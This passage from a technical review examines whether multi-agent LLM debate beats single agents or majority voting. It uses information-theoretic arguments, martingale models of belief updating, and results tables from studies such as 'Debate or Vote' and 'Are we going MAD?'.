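For someone who already has $C$, the message adds nothing, so $I(Y;M \mid C) = 0$. The term $I(Y;C \mid M)$ can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

This is the Data Processing Inequality. Tran and Kiela then apply it to error rates. An agent that has $C$ could always write the group's message itself and apply whatever decision rule the group uses, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than that of an agent with only $M$. In the example, an agent with the full text can always name the city, while an agent with only the message has to guess between two.

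The argument compares a reader of the full context $C$ with a reader who has only the messages $M$. In many systems, including most debates, each agent also has the question, and an agent with both $C$ and $M$ has lost no information. The assumption $M = g(C)$ fails if an agent's search tool finds a document that the single agent never sees. The derivation doesn't include a thinking-token budget, although Tran and Kiela present the argument as one about fixed budgets. Any claim about equal budgets therefore has to rest on their experiments.

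Tran and Kiela also consider what happens when a model fails to use all of its context, as often happens with long or noisy texts. They write $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ for the part that the model effectively uses at degradation level $\alpha$. Each higher level is a further garbling of the one below it, so the same inequality gives

$$I(Y;\tilde{C}_{\alpha_1}) \ge I(Y;\tilde{C}_{\alpha_2}) \quad \text{for } \alpha_1 \le \alpha_2.$$

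The group's messages still can't contain more information than $C$, but they may contain more than $\tilde{C}_\alpha$. If the single agent overlooks the key passage and guesses among all four cities, it's right 25% of the time, while an agent that reads a message narrowing the answer to two cities is right 50% of the time. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that groups become competitive as context use gets worse, and test this experimentally.

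This extension also assumes that the agents writing the messages read the original context well. That's plausible if each agent reads a short piece of a long document. If they all read the whole document as badly as the single agent does, their messages are also based on a garbled text, and splitting the work has no obvious benefit.

### Questions that already fix their answers

In mathematics, the question usually determines the answer. For example, if the question asks for the smaller prime factor of a 1,000-digit product of two large primes, only one number is correct. Any agent that has the question then has all the information about the answer $Y$, and the Data Processing Inequality becomes an equality. The inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer one agent to several, or several to one, because the difficulty lies in computing the answer.

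Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a general version of this. If the agents' private evidence gives no information about the answer beyond what they all share, no conversation between them can add any either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the proof concerns ideal readers. Real models improve with extra computation on the same text, and communication is one way to use that computation, so the proof doesn't imply that a debate is worse than a vote with the same number of tokens.

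Communication can add information when agents hold different evidence. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's examples, the answer is 1 if an odd number of three independent random bits are ones. No two of the bits give any information about the answer, so agents that hold one bit each would have to share all three to find it. Agents may still fail to share the right facts or to combine them correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for four-option questions among debating agents, the agents scored below random guessing.

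For readers with limited computing power, a different measure of information is more useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define one called V-information. It starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of those rules achieves,

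$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

and the usable information in $X$ is the reduction from having it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If the set is limited, the Data Processing Inequality can fail. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but almost none of it is usable to someone who can't break the code. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without adding any in the ordinary sense.

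The factoring problem works the same way. A message that names the factor gives an ideal reader no information beyond what is in the question, but it spares a real reader an impossible search, and the reader can check the factor with one division. So messages between agents can be useful even when the Data Processing Inequality rules out any gain in information. But a line in a single agent's chain of thought can help in the same way, so V-information removes an argument against groups of agents but doesn't give a reason to prefer them.

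*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) continues in this direction by proposing a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data. It argues that for such observers, computation can create information and the order of the data matters. The paper is mainly about learning from data, so it doesn't settle whether one context or several would be better for reasoning.

### Whether debate makes agents more likely to be right

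In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied whether agents do better by debating than by voting on their initial answers. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. (Formally, the agent first draws a random belief from a Dirichlet distribution, but the probabilities are the same.) After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

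Suppose three agents each start with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, 1.8 of them give the right answer. The expected belief in that answer after one round is

$$\frac{3 + 1.8}{5 + 3} = 0.6.$$

If all three are right, the belief rises to 0.75, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 0.375. Those changes cancel on average.

To prove this in general, let an agent have total weight $A$ and belief $p$ in the right answer, so that the right answer has weight $pA$. If the agent reads $n$ answers from agents whose average belief is also $p$, its expected new belief is $(pA + pn)/(A + n) = p$. A sequence is called a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

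The condition about average beliefs holds when identical agents all read each other, and also when a single agent reads only its own previous answers. In this model, self-review therefore helps no more than debate, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer one agent to several. The condition can fail when agents are arranged in a line or ring and read only their neighbours.

Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the gain comes from the vote. The theorem concerns individual beliefs, but the example can be extended to the final vote. After one round, all three agents share a belief of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5 or 0.375, depending on whether three, two, one or none of them were initially right. Averaged over these cases, a second vote is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less than the 64.8% of the initial vote, because the debate has made the agents' errors more alike.

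They also prove that the initial vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. If each agent is right with probability $p > 1/2$, then a vote among $N$ agents gives the right answer with probability at least $1 - e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$. For three agents that are each right 60% of the time, this lower bound is only 5.8%, while the true probability is 64.8%, so the formula is informative only for large groups.

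The main limitation is that the agents in the mathematical model only count answers. They never read another agent's argument and recognize that it's better than their own, which is supposed to be the benefit of debate. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents respond only to how popular an answer is, but it doesn't show that real language models behave this way.

### The experiments in "Debate or Vote"

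Choi and colleagues also tested five agents on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and choosing between two replies. The table compares one agent, a two-round debate in which each agent reads all the others' answers, and a vote over the answers the agents gave before debating. Because the arithmetic results were unusual, the table also gives averages for the other six sets.

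| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | Llama 3.1-8B, all seven | Llama 3.1-8B, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Debate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Vote | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

With Qwen, voting's three-point advantage over debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods tied on the other six sets. Voting's advantage with Llama is more general. With a larger Qwen model and GPT-4, voting and two-round debate scored within about a point of each other. These results don't suggest that debate adds much to voting, which takes less compute.

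Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different personas. On 272 medical questions, a two-round debate among personas such as a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2%, and a vote among them scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions. On grade-school maths, a vote among personas scored 93.7% and a debate scored 80.3%.

The evidence for the martingale is weaker. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. It stayed at about 80% for Qwen on the medical questions, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, it was 54.0% in round 1, while single runs of the same model averaged 81.4%. The paper numbers the initial answers as round 0, so accuracy seems to have dropped sharply as soon as the agents read each other's answers. If so, debate harmed these small models on arithmetic, whereas the theorem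 predicts no average effect.

Their results also suggest that part of the apparent benefit of debate in earlier work may have come from code that failed to recognise correct answers. Debate beat voting on grade-school maths by 75.3% to 67.0% when they extracted answers with the code from the original 2023 debate paper, but voting won by 94.0% to 88.7% when they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format.

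### When debate can have a positive drift

Choi and colleagues suggest ways to make a debate more likely to reach the correct answer. In one variant, any agent that gives a correct answer keeps it from then on. This beat voting by a wide margin, but it requires the answer key. Two variants that don't need the key nudge agents toward the majority answer. In two-round debates, they raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below plain voting.

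Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simpler way to see when a round of discussion helps. Let $p$ be the agents' average accuracy, $r$ the chance that an agent corrects a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it abandons a right one. One round changes the average accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,s,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is greater than $r/(r+s)$. If agents correct 30% of wrong answers and abandon 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. A group at 60% accuracy rises to 66%, while a group at 90% falls to 84%. The formula assumes that $r$ and $s$ stay the same however many colleagues agree, which is unlikely in practice. Still, it shows why discussion might help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even if the agents are equally good at correcting mistakes in both cases. The same arithmetic applies to a critic persona that reviews a draft in a single output.

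Several replies to the martingale result rely on assumptions that make corrections more likely than they are in the counting model. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident answers, so the expected belief in the right answer rises if confidence is correlated with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique", an agent's own judgement of the arguments it has read, and shows that belief drifts toward the truth if training makes this judgement accurate enough. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

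These theorems don't contradict each other, since they describe different agents. Whether debate helps depends on how well a model can tell a good argument from a bad one, and only experiments can measure that.

### Evidence that agents see only once

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the Data Processing Inequality to reasoning over many rounds. Here the quantity of interest is how much the agents' text still reflects the evidence they received, not whether their answer is right. Let $E$ be the evidence and $O^t$ everything the agents write in round $t$. Shin calls a system closed if it meets four conditions:

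- Every step uses the same model.
- The agents receive the evidence once, at the start.
- Each round depends only on the outputs of the previous round and the model.
- The system treats all agents alike when it combines their outputs.

The evidence can then influence later rounds only through earlier ones, and so

$$I(E;O^{t+1}) \le I(E;O^t).$$

The proof assumes only that the evidence arrives once and that each round depends on the last. Shin accepts that mixing different models wouldn't reverse the inequality. Shin also claims that a step always loses information when it merges different outputs into one, as a summary does. This claim is too strong, because merging two phrasings of the same fact loses nothing about the evidence.

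Many debates don't meet the conditions. The debate prompt that Choi and colleagues used repeats the question in every round, including any evidence it contains. Shin proves that the bound doesn't apply to a system that rereads its evidence. If each round also adds to the earlier text without removing any, the amount of information about the evidence can't fall.

The bound fits a chain of agents that receive only each other's summaries much better than it fits a single agent. Shin lists single-agent chain of thought among the methods that the bound may cover, and suggests that long internal reasoning makes the loss worse. But a model that writes in one continuous context can still see the original evidence at every step, unless the context gets too long and is truncated.

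In Shin's main experiment, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged 300 scientific claims against evidence. Shin split each response into small claims and scored how well the evidence supported them, from 0 to 1. (Shin notes that this score doesn't directly estimate mutual information, so the experiment isn't a direct test of the theorem.)

| Method | Accuracy | Support from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
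| DebateCV, a debate method | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate reduced to a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Shin's method, which rereads the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

The near-zero score for the vote mostly results from how Shin measured support. The output was a verdict of about 30 characters, which left almost no claims to check, and a single agent that printed only its verdict would have the same problem. DebateCV's drop is more informative because that system still produced arguments. Rereading the evidence kept the reasoning about as well supported as a direct answer, but accuracy was more than ten points lower. Since a wrong conclusion can come from reasoning that stays close to the evidence, we can't use a bound on lost evidence to tell which system will answer more questions correctly.

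## Direct comparisons between one agent and several copies of the same model

The simplest experiment is to give the same questions to one copy of a model and to a group of copies. Since every agent runs on the same model, the group can't win because its models contain more knowledge. But most of these studies give the group several times as many model calls, and some give it different prompts, so a win may come from those differences rather than from using several agents. A tie or a loss is more informative, because the group usually had more calls and still did no better.

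### The effect of a worked example

*Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared one copy of GPT-3.5 with several kinds of group discussion. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who introduced SPP.) The comparison used 100 common-sense questions from ECQA, 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and all 460 problems in FOLIO-wiki, which asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises.

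The groups had up to three rounds to discuss each question. Some used the debate method of Du and colleagues, with three or six agents. Others used the angel-and-devil debate with a judge. The paper's own method, CMD, splits six agents into groups, and each agent sees the full reasoning of its own group but only the answers of the other groups. The agents then vote, and an extra "secretary" agent breaks any tie.

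Each setup ran with and without a demonstration, a solved example in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without the demonstration and then with it.

| Method | ECQA | GSM8K | FOLIO-wiki | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 63 → 67 | 69 → 83 | 70.2 → 76.1 | 67.4 → 75.4 |
| Angel-and-devil debate | 55 → 58 | 74 → 78 | 61.3 → 74.1 | 63.4 → 70.0 |
| Debate, 3 agents | 67 → 65 | 78 → 81 | 70.0 → 75.7 | 71.7 → 73.9 |
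| Debate, 6 agents | 65 → 64 | 74 → 78 | 69.1 → 74.8 | 69.4 → 72.3 |
| CMD, 6 agents | 64 → 63 | 75 → 83 | 73.3 → 77.4 | 70.8 → 74.5 |

(The paper prints 75.63 as the single agent's average with an example, but its three scores average 75.36.)

Three-agent debate was 4.3 points ahead of the single agent without the example and 1.5 points behind with it. Neither gap is large for samples of this size. The standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points if we treat the scores as independent, though it's probably somewhat smaller because both methods answered the same questions. Debate's lead without the example also came entirely from the two sets of 100 questions. On FOLIO-wiki, by far the largest set, debate got one fewer question right than the single agent.

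Wang and colleagues conclude that discussion helps mainly when the prompt has no example. Their more detailed tests on FOLIO-wiki suggest that other parts of the prompt matter too. When they added a description of the task that clarified, among other things, the difference between "false" and "unknown", three-agent debate scored 75.7% and the single agent 73.3%. When they also described the answer format, the single agent scored 73.9% and all the discussions scored lower, between 70.0% and 72.0%. Neither prompt had a worked example. Adding the answer format lowered the debate's score by more than five points, which is more than the usual gap between one agent and a group.

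Still, the single agent made one call per question, while three agents in three rounds can make nine. The tie is therefore decent evidence that one agent was enough for these tasks, but not that simulated perspectives were the reason, because the strong prompt had no personas. Its FOLIO-wiki example showed the model how to write out a deduction clearly, by labelling each premise and citing the labels at every step.

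Wang and colleagues also looked at questions that the single agent got right and a discussion got wrong, and described two kinds of error. In a judge mistake, the agents disagree and the one with the final say picks a wrong answer. This can happen in the angel-and-devil debate, and in CMD when there is a tie. In wrong answer propagation, an agent starts with the right answer but switches after reading the others' wrong ones. They call this the most common mistake in discussions, and it can happen even when most of the agents were right at first. This was a case study, so it doesn't establish how often either error occurs.

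Both errors could also occur when a single output contains several personas. In SPP, the leading persona decides what to do with the criticism, much as a judge would, and each later persona reads what the earlier ones wrote.

### SPP against debate on medical questions

In *Are we going MAD?*, Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) compared debate with several single-agent prompts, including SPP, on medical questions. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,273 US medical licensing exam questions from MedQA, 123 clinical questions from MMLU, and 500 PubMedQA questions that each come with a text to read. The table gives a range for methods they ran in several configurations.

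| Method | MedQA | Clinical MMLU | PubMedQA | Cost of the MedQA run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, "think step by step" | 49–51% | 65–67% | 74–77% | $4 |
| One agent, SPP | 53% | 70% | 69% | $6 |
| One agent, worked examples with reasoning | 56% | 70% | 79% | $6 |
| Vote over five, "think step by step" | 54% | 70% | 78% | $22 |
| Vote over five, worked examples with reasoning | 59% | 85% | 79% | $32 |
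| Angel-and-devil debate | 49–51% | 67–71% | 69–71% | $14–15 |
| ChatEval, a debate framework | 53–57% | 73–79% | 72–77% | $20–37 |
| Debate (Du and colleagues' method) | 57–61% | 67–75% | 72–77% | $18–59 |

On MedQA, SPP scored 4 to 8 points below every version of Du and colleagues' debate. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the larger gaps are well outside the noise. SPP also scored below that debate on PubMedQA, and about level with it on the small MMLU set. This is direct evidence against the idea that one prompt with several personas matches a group, but it's limited to GPT-3.5, and SPP's inventors had already found that the method didn't help models weaker than GPT-4. Smit and colleagues print more than one version of the SPP prompt, and the one they scored may not be the one SPP's inventors recommended.

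A single agent without personas did better. When GPT-3.5 was given five solved exam questions with explanations that clinicians had selected, one copy scored higher than every debate on PubMedQA and cost at most a quarter as much as the debate that scored closest to it. On MedQA it scored 56%, compared with 61% for the best debate. A vote over five such answers scored 59%, and the remaining difference is within the noise.

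But the debates didn't have those examples. Among methods that used the plain "think step by step" prompt, a debate between two agents over two rounds scored 58% on MedQA for $18, while a vote over five answers scored 54% for $22. The debate cost less, so extra computation can't easily explain its lead. The gap is only about two standard errors, though, and the same debate scored lower than the vote on the other two sets (67% against 70%, and 76% against 78%). Smit and colleagues ran each configuration once, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of these differences.

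Their other main finding is that debate's performance depends heavily on its settings. In the angel-and-devil debate, the prompt tells the devil to disagree with the angel's answer, whether or not it is right. Smit and colleagues told the agents to agree with each other a certain percentage of the time, and varied the percentage. On 376 exam questions, the best setting improved the angel-and-devil debate by about 15% and Du and colleagues' method by about 5%. On the full MedQA set, telling the agents to agree 90% of the time raised the angel-and-devil debate from the lowest score among the debate methods to the highest score in the whole benchmark.

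That result is probably slightly overstated, because the 376 questions used to choose the setting were a subset of MedQA. It also conflicts with Du and colleagues' finding that more stubborn agents gave better final answers in maths. So a comparison between debate and one agent may mostly reflect how well the debate was tuned. It may also reflect how well the single agent was prompted, since its score on MedQA ranged from 49% to 56% depending on the prompt.

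### Five debate methods against chain of thought

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Five of the benchmarks test general knowledge, two test maths and two test programming. Each debate used about six model calls per question. The paper's "Multi-Persona" method is the angel-and-devil debate, not SPP.

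For each of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a debate method differed significantly from a single chain of thought. Four of the methods won in roughly 15% of combinations or fewer, and the angel-and-devil debate never won. On the general-knowledge benchmarks, which make up 20 of the 36 combinations, the results were:

| Debate method | Won | Tied | Lost |
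|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| ChatEval | 15% | 55% | 30% |
| AgentVerse | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Angel-and-devil debate | 0% | 35% | 65% |

A tie here only means that the test found no significant difference. With three runs per method it could easily miss a small one.

Earlier papers had reported that debate works, and Zhang and colleagues largely reproduced this. With GPT-4o mini, the debates beat a single agent that answered directly in 34 of 45 cases. But many of the earlier papers had used only that weak baseline. These are some of the GPT-4o mini scores, in percent:

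| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| One agent, chain of thought | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Vote over chains of thought | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 | – |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 85.6 |

On MMLU, debate looks like a nine-point improvement over a direct answer, but the single instruction "let's think step by step" gave fifteen. There are exceptions in debate's favor. AgentVerse, which has a verifier check the experts' work, beat chain of thought by 7.5 points on the programming problems in HumanEval. Du and colleagues' method had a small lead on both maths benchmarks. (The paper's text says that this method trailed chain of thought on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, which its own table contradicts.)

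The comparison also makes debate look worse than it should, because the single agent was told to think step by step while the debaters used their original prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave Du and colleagues' debaters chain-of-thought prompts as well, debate beat a single chain of thought on eight of the nine benchmarks. Much of the deficit in the table above therefore came from the prompt, so the losses don't show that talking to other agents makes a model worse at reasoning.

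Voting is possible on seven of the benchmarks, all except the two programming ones. Even with the better prompts, debate scored below a vote on five of those seven. The results fit the claim that the gains come mostly from extra computation. They give less support to the claim that one agent is enough, because one chain of thought scored below a properly prompted debate.

### One conversation that plays every role

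In the studies so far, the single agent and the group had different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* avoids this by running the same workflow, a program that specifies which roles act, in what order and with which tools, in two ways. One version calls the model separately for each role, and the other uses a single conversation in which the model changes roles. The paper's simulation proof doesn't cover this implementation, so it can't be used to support the experimental results.

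The workflows came from two automatic search methods, AFlow and OneFlow, which Xu and colleagues developed. In OneFlow, one model proposes changes to the workflow and a second criticises them, partly to make the workflow cheaper, so it tends to find workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. In both methods, Claude Sonnet 4 designed the workflows over 20 rounds and GPT-4o mini carried them out. The table gives the percentage score on each benchmark and the cost of the run.

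| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 ($0.20) | 91.1 ($0.20) | 91.6 ($0.03) | 92.1 ($0.02) |
| MBPP | 78.8 ($0.39) | 78.8 ($0.28) | 81.1 ($0.07) | 81.4 ($0.06) |
| GSM8K | 93.6 ($1.13) | 92.9 ($0.70) | 93.0 ($0.62) | 93.3 ($0.39) |
| MATH | 55.6 ($2.34) | 53.8 ($2.04) | 53.4 ($0.82) | 54.1 ($0.68) |
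| HotpotQA | 72.1 ($1.44) | 68.4 ($0.53) | 73.5 ($0.28) | 73.5 ($0.28) |
| DROP | 83.1 ($0.77) | 81.1 ($0.35) | 81.1 ($0.32) | 81.7 ($0.28) |
| Average (total cost) | 78.9 ($6.28) | 77.7 ($4.09) | 79.0 ($2.14) | 79.4 ($1.71) |

Xu and colleagues summarise this as a single agent matching or slightly exceeding the group. That's accurate for OneFlow, where the single conversation did at least as well on every benchmark, but too generous for AFlow, where it scored lower on four of the six. It trailed by 0.7 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on MATH, 2.0 on DROP and 3.7 on HotpotQA. HotpotQA scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs, so random variation doesn't explain the gap on that benchmark.

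The paper doesn't establish why AFlow's workflows suffered. Some of them may generate several answers and then choose among them, and those answers are less independent in a single conversation. HotpotQA also involves several articles, and earlier replies may have distracted the model from them. OneFlow's workflows have fewer steps, so either problem would probably affect them less. OneFlow's two versions have the same score and cost on HotpotQA, which suggests that the workflow had only one agent to begin with. If so, that tie is not evidence about merging agents.

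The savings come from the KV cache. When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens and uses the result to weight their values. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they don't change when the text gets longer. The software that runs the model can therefore store them in the cache and reuse them.

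Suppose a question has 1,000 tokens, and three roles each have 100 tokens of instructions and write a 500-token reply. If separate agents each read their instructions, the question and all earlier replies, they process 1,100, then 1,600, then 2,100 input tokens, or 4,800 in total. They can't share a cache because each agent's context begins with different instructions, which change the keys and values of everything after them. In a single conversation, the model processes the question and each set of instructions only once, or 1,300 tokens in total. It doesn't have to process earlier replies again because it cached their keys and values as it wrote them.

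The dollar savings for GPT-4o mini are estimates. Xu and colleagues couldn't control a commercial model's cache, so they counted each token of the final conversation once, as if reusing stored text were free. Providers usually charge a reduced price for reused text, so real savings would be smaller. When the researchers ran the open model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval with a working cache, a single conversation was little or no faster than separate calls. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem as one conversation and 55.0 as separate calls. OneFlow's took 4.8 seconds as one conversation and 4.3 as separate calls, and it completed 1.7 problems per second instead of 2.5. Accuracy rose from 86.8% with separate calls to 90.5% with one conversation for AFlow, and from 87.0% to 87.4% for OneFlow.

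Xu and colleagues also tried TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to plan a trip. Using one conversation gave the same success rate as using separate agents and cost less.

This design isolates the effect of separate contexts better than the other comparisons between one agent and a group. Both versions use the same model, roles and tools, and with AFlow's workflow on Qwen-3 8B they also produced about the same amount of text (1,739 tokens per problem in one conversation and 1,753 in separate calls). The results suggest that separate contexts add little to a workflow of cooperating roles, at least on short problems, though they sometimes help.

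Both versions have roles, so comparing them can't show whether the roles themselves help. Testing that would require a third version with the same steps but no role names, such as "check the solution above for errors" in place of "you are the reviewer". The workflows also beat a plain chain of thought, which averaged 75.3 on these benchmarks, but we can't attribute that lead to the roles, because the search had tuned each workflow on sample questions from the same benchmark and some workflows could do things that a chain of thought can't, such as run code.

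### Agents that abandon correct answers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at why debate so often fails to beat a vote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had three copies of a model answer separately, took a majority vote, and then let the copies debate for two rounds and vote again. They used 100 questions from each benchmark and repeated this five times. The first vote shows what the group would have scored without communication.

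| Model | Benchmark | One agent | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| | MMLU | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| | GSM8K | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| | MMLU | 55.6% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| | GSM8K | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 41.6% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
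| | MMLU | 34.0% | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| | GSM8K | 34.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% |

Llama's results on GSM8K show how the choice of baseline can mislead. Voting among several copies raised the score eleven points above that of one agent, and debate then lowered it by three. A comparison of debate with one agent alone would show a gain of almost eight points and miss that loss. With GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models, debate changed the voting score by less than a point in either direction.

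The clearest sign of a benefit from debate was for Mistral on grade-school maths, where debate scored 2.8 points higher than voting, though each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On MMLU, the same model fell to 24.4%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for a discussion round, accuracy can fall from 34% only if agents are about twice as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Some of the drop could come from code that failed to read the answers, a problem Choi and colleagues found in other debates. Wynn and colleagues report that models often switched from correct to incorrect answers in response to other agents' reasoning, and attribute this to a preference for agreement over challenge.

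*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges, including three copies of Qwen3-4B that debated their verdicts. The copies ran with different amounts of randomness to make them less alike. If all three agreed at the start, the debate ended there. When they disagreed, incorrect arguments from the others swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. The procedure asked each agent to critique the answers, and a correct agent that faced two opposing arguments often came to doubt its own. Even so, the group was only slightly less accurate than one agent (87.04% versus 87.81%). Debate could do harm only on questions where the copies disagreed, and it presumably corrected some wrong verdicts too.

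Many of these switches would have happened without any peers, so not all of them are conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared three conditions: agents reconsidered their answers alone, after seeing which answers the others had chosen, or after seeing the others' reasoning as well. On two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, agents changed 37% and 39% of their answers when reconsidering alone. Seeing the others' choices added 7 to 10 percentage points, and seeing their reasoning added about 4 more.

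The paper counts a switch as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and adopted a peer's answer when it saw the others' choices. Among answers that were stable when the agent was alone, about 29% met this definition on both sets. So agents do conform, but on MMLU-Pro, more than half of the answers that changed after the agent saw its peers' choices also changed when it was alone, though not always to the same answer. These figures include changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so we can't tell from them how many were mistakes.

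In a separate test, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. A sceptic persona in a single output is also a request to reconsider, so it could lead the model to abandon correct answers even with no other agent involved.

Unlike some studies, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents don't give in easily. On its logic problems, agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. A lone agent with the right answer was more likely to keep it than a lone agent with a wrong answer was to correct it. This gives some protection against wrong answers spreading, but it also means that agents are slow to learn from each other. In most of the successful debates, agents overturned a wrong consensus. Debate has the most to offer in these cases, because a vote would keep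 the wrong answer.

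## Comparisons that hold the amount of reasoning equal

Researchers can remove the multi-agent system's advantage in model calls by giving both sides the same amount of a resource, such as calls or tokens. The choice of resource matters because a debate requires processing much more input text than a vote does.

### Counting the tokens in a debate

Suppose a question is 200 tokens long and every answer is 300. Three agents answer it, then revise twice, each time after rereading the question and the other two agents' latest answers. Each agent reads 200 tokens in the first round and 200 + 2 × 300 = 800 tokens in each later round. In total, the agents read 3 × 200 + 6 × 800 = 5,400 tokens.

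| Method | Answers | Tokens written | Tokens read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Vote over nine samples | 9 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| Debate, 3 agents and 3 rounds | 9 | 2,700 | 5,400 | 8,100 |

This debate produces nine times as much reasoning as a single answer. A vote over nine samples produces as much as the debate, so comparing the debate with that vote is a much better test of whether communication helps. The debate still uses more tokens in total, and the vote would need about 16 samples to match it.

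Ferreira and colleagues ran the three-by-three comparison on 23 open models. Averaged over arithmetic, grade-school maths, exam questions and common sense, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and a vote over nine samples 84.8%. Debate and voting differed significantly only on common sense, where voting scored 2.3 points higher. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when tokens read are included, and took 1.6 times as long. Debate with personas averaged 81.9%. The personas were deliberately odd (one was a Zen master who speaks in koans), but trios of nearly identical personas did even worse.

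In the same experiment, debate at first seemed to trail voting by 1.8 points, largely because of a technical fault. For five models that write long reasoning, the debate transcript had filled the available context, so agents returned empty answers, which the scoring code marked wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran those debates with more room, the gap fell to less than 0.1 points.

### Early tests with equal numbers of calls

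Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the debate of Du and colleagues on GPT-3.5, with the same prompts but all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K instead of 100. One answer scored 76.7%. The other scores were:

| Answers written | Vote | Debate, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Voting beat debate by 5.2 points, or nearly four standard errors, when each used nine answers. Going from six answers to nine improved voting but not debate.

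In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) made similar comparisons on five sets of questions, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Their debate used 18 calls, with six agents over three rounds. Voting usually did best, except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well as the other methods.

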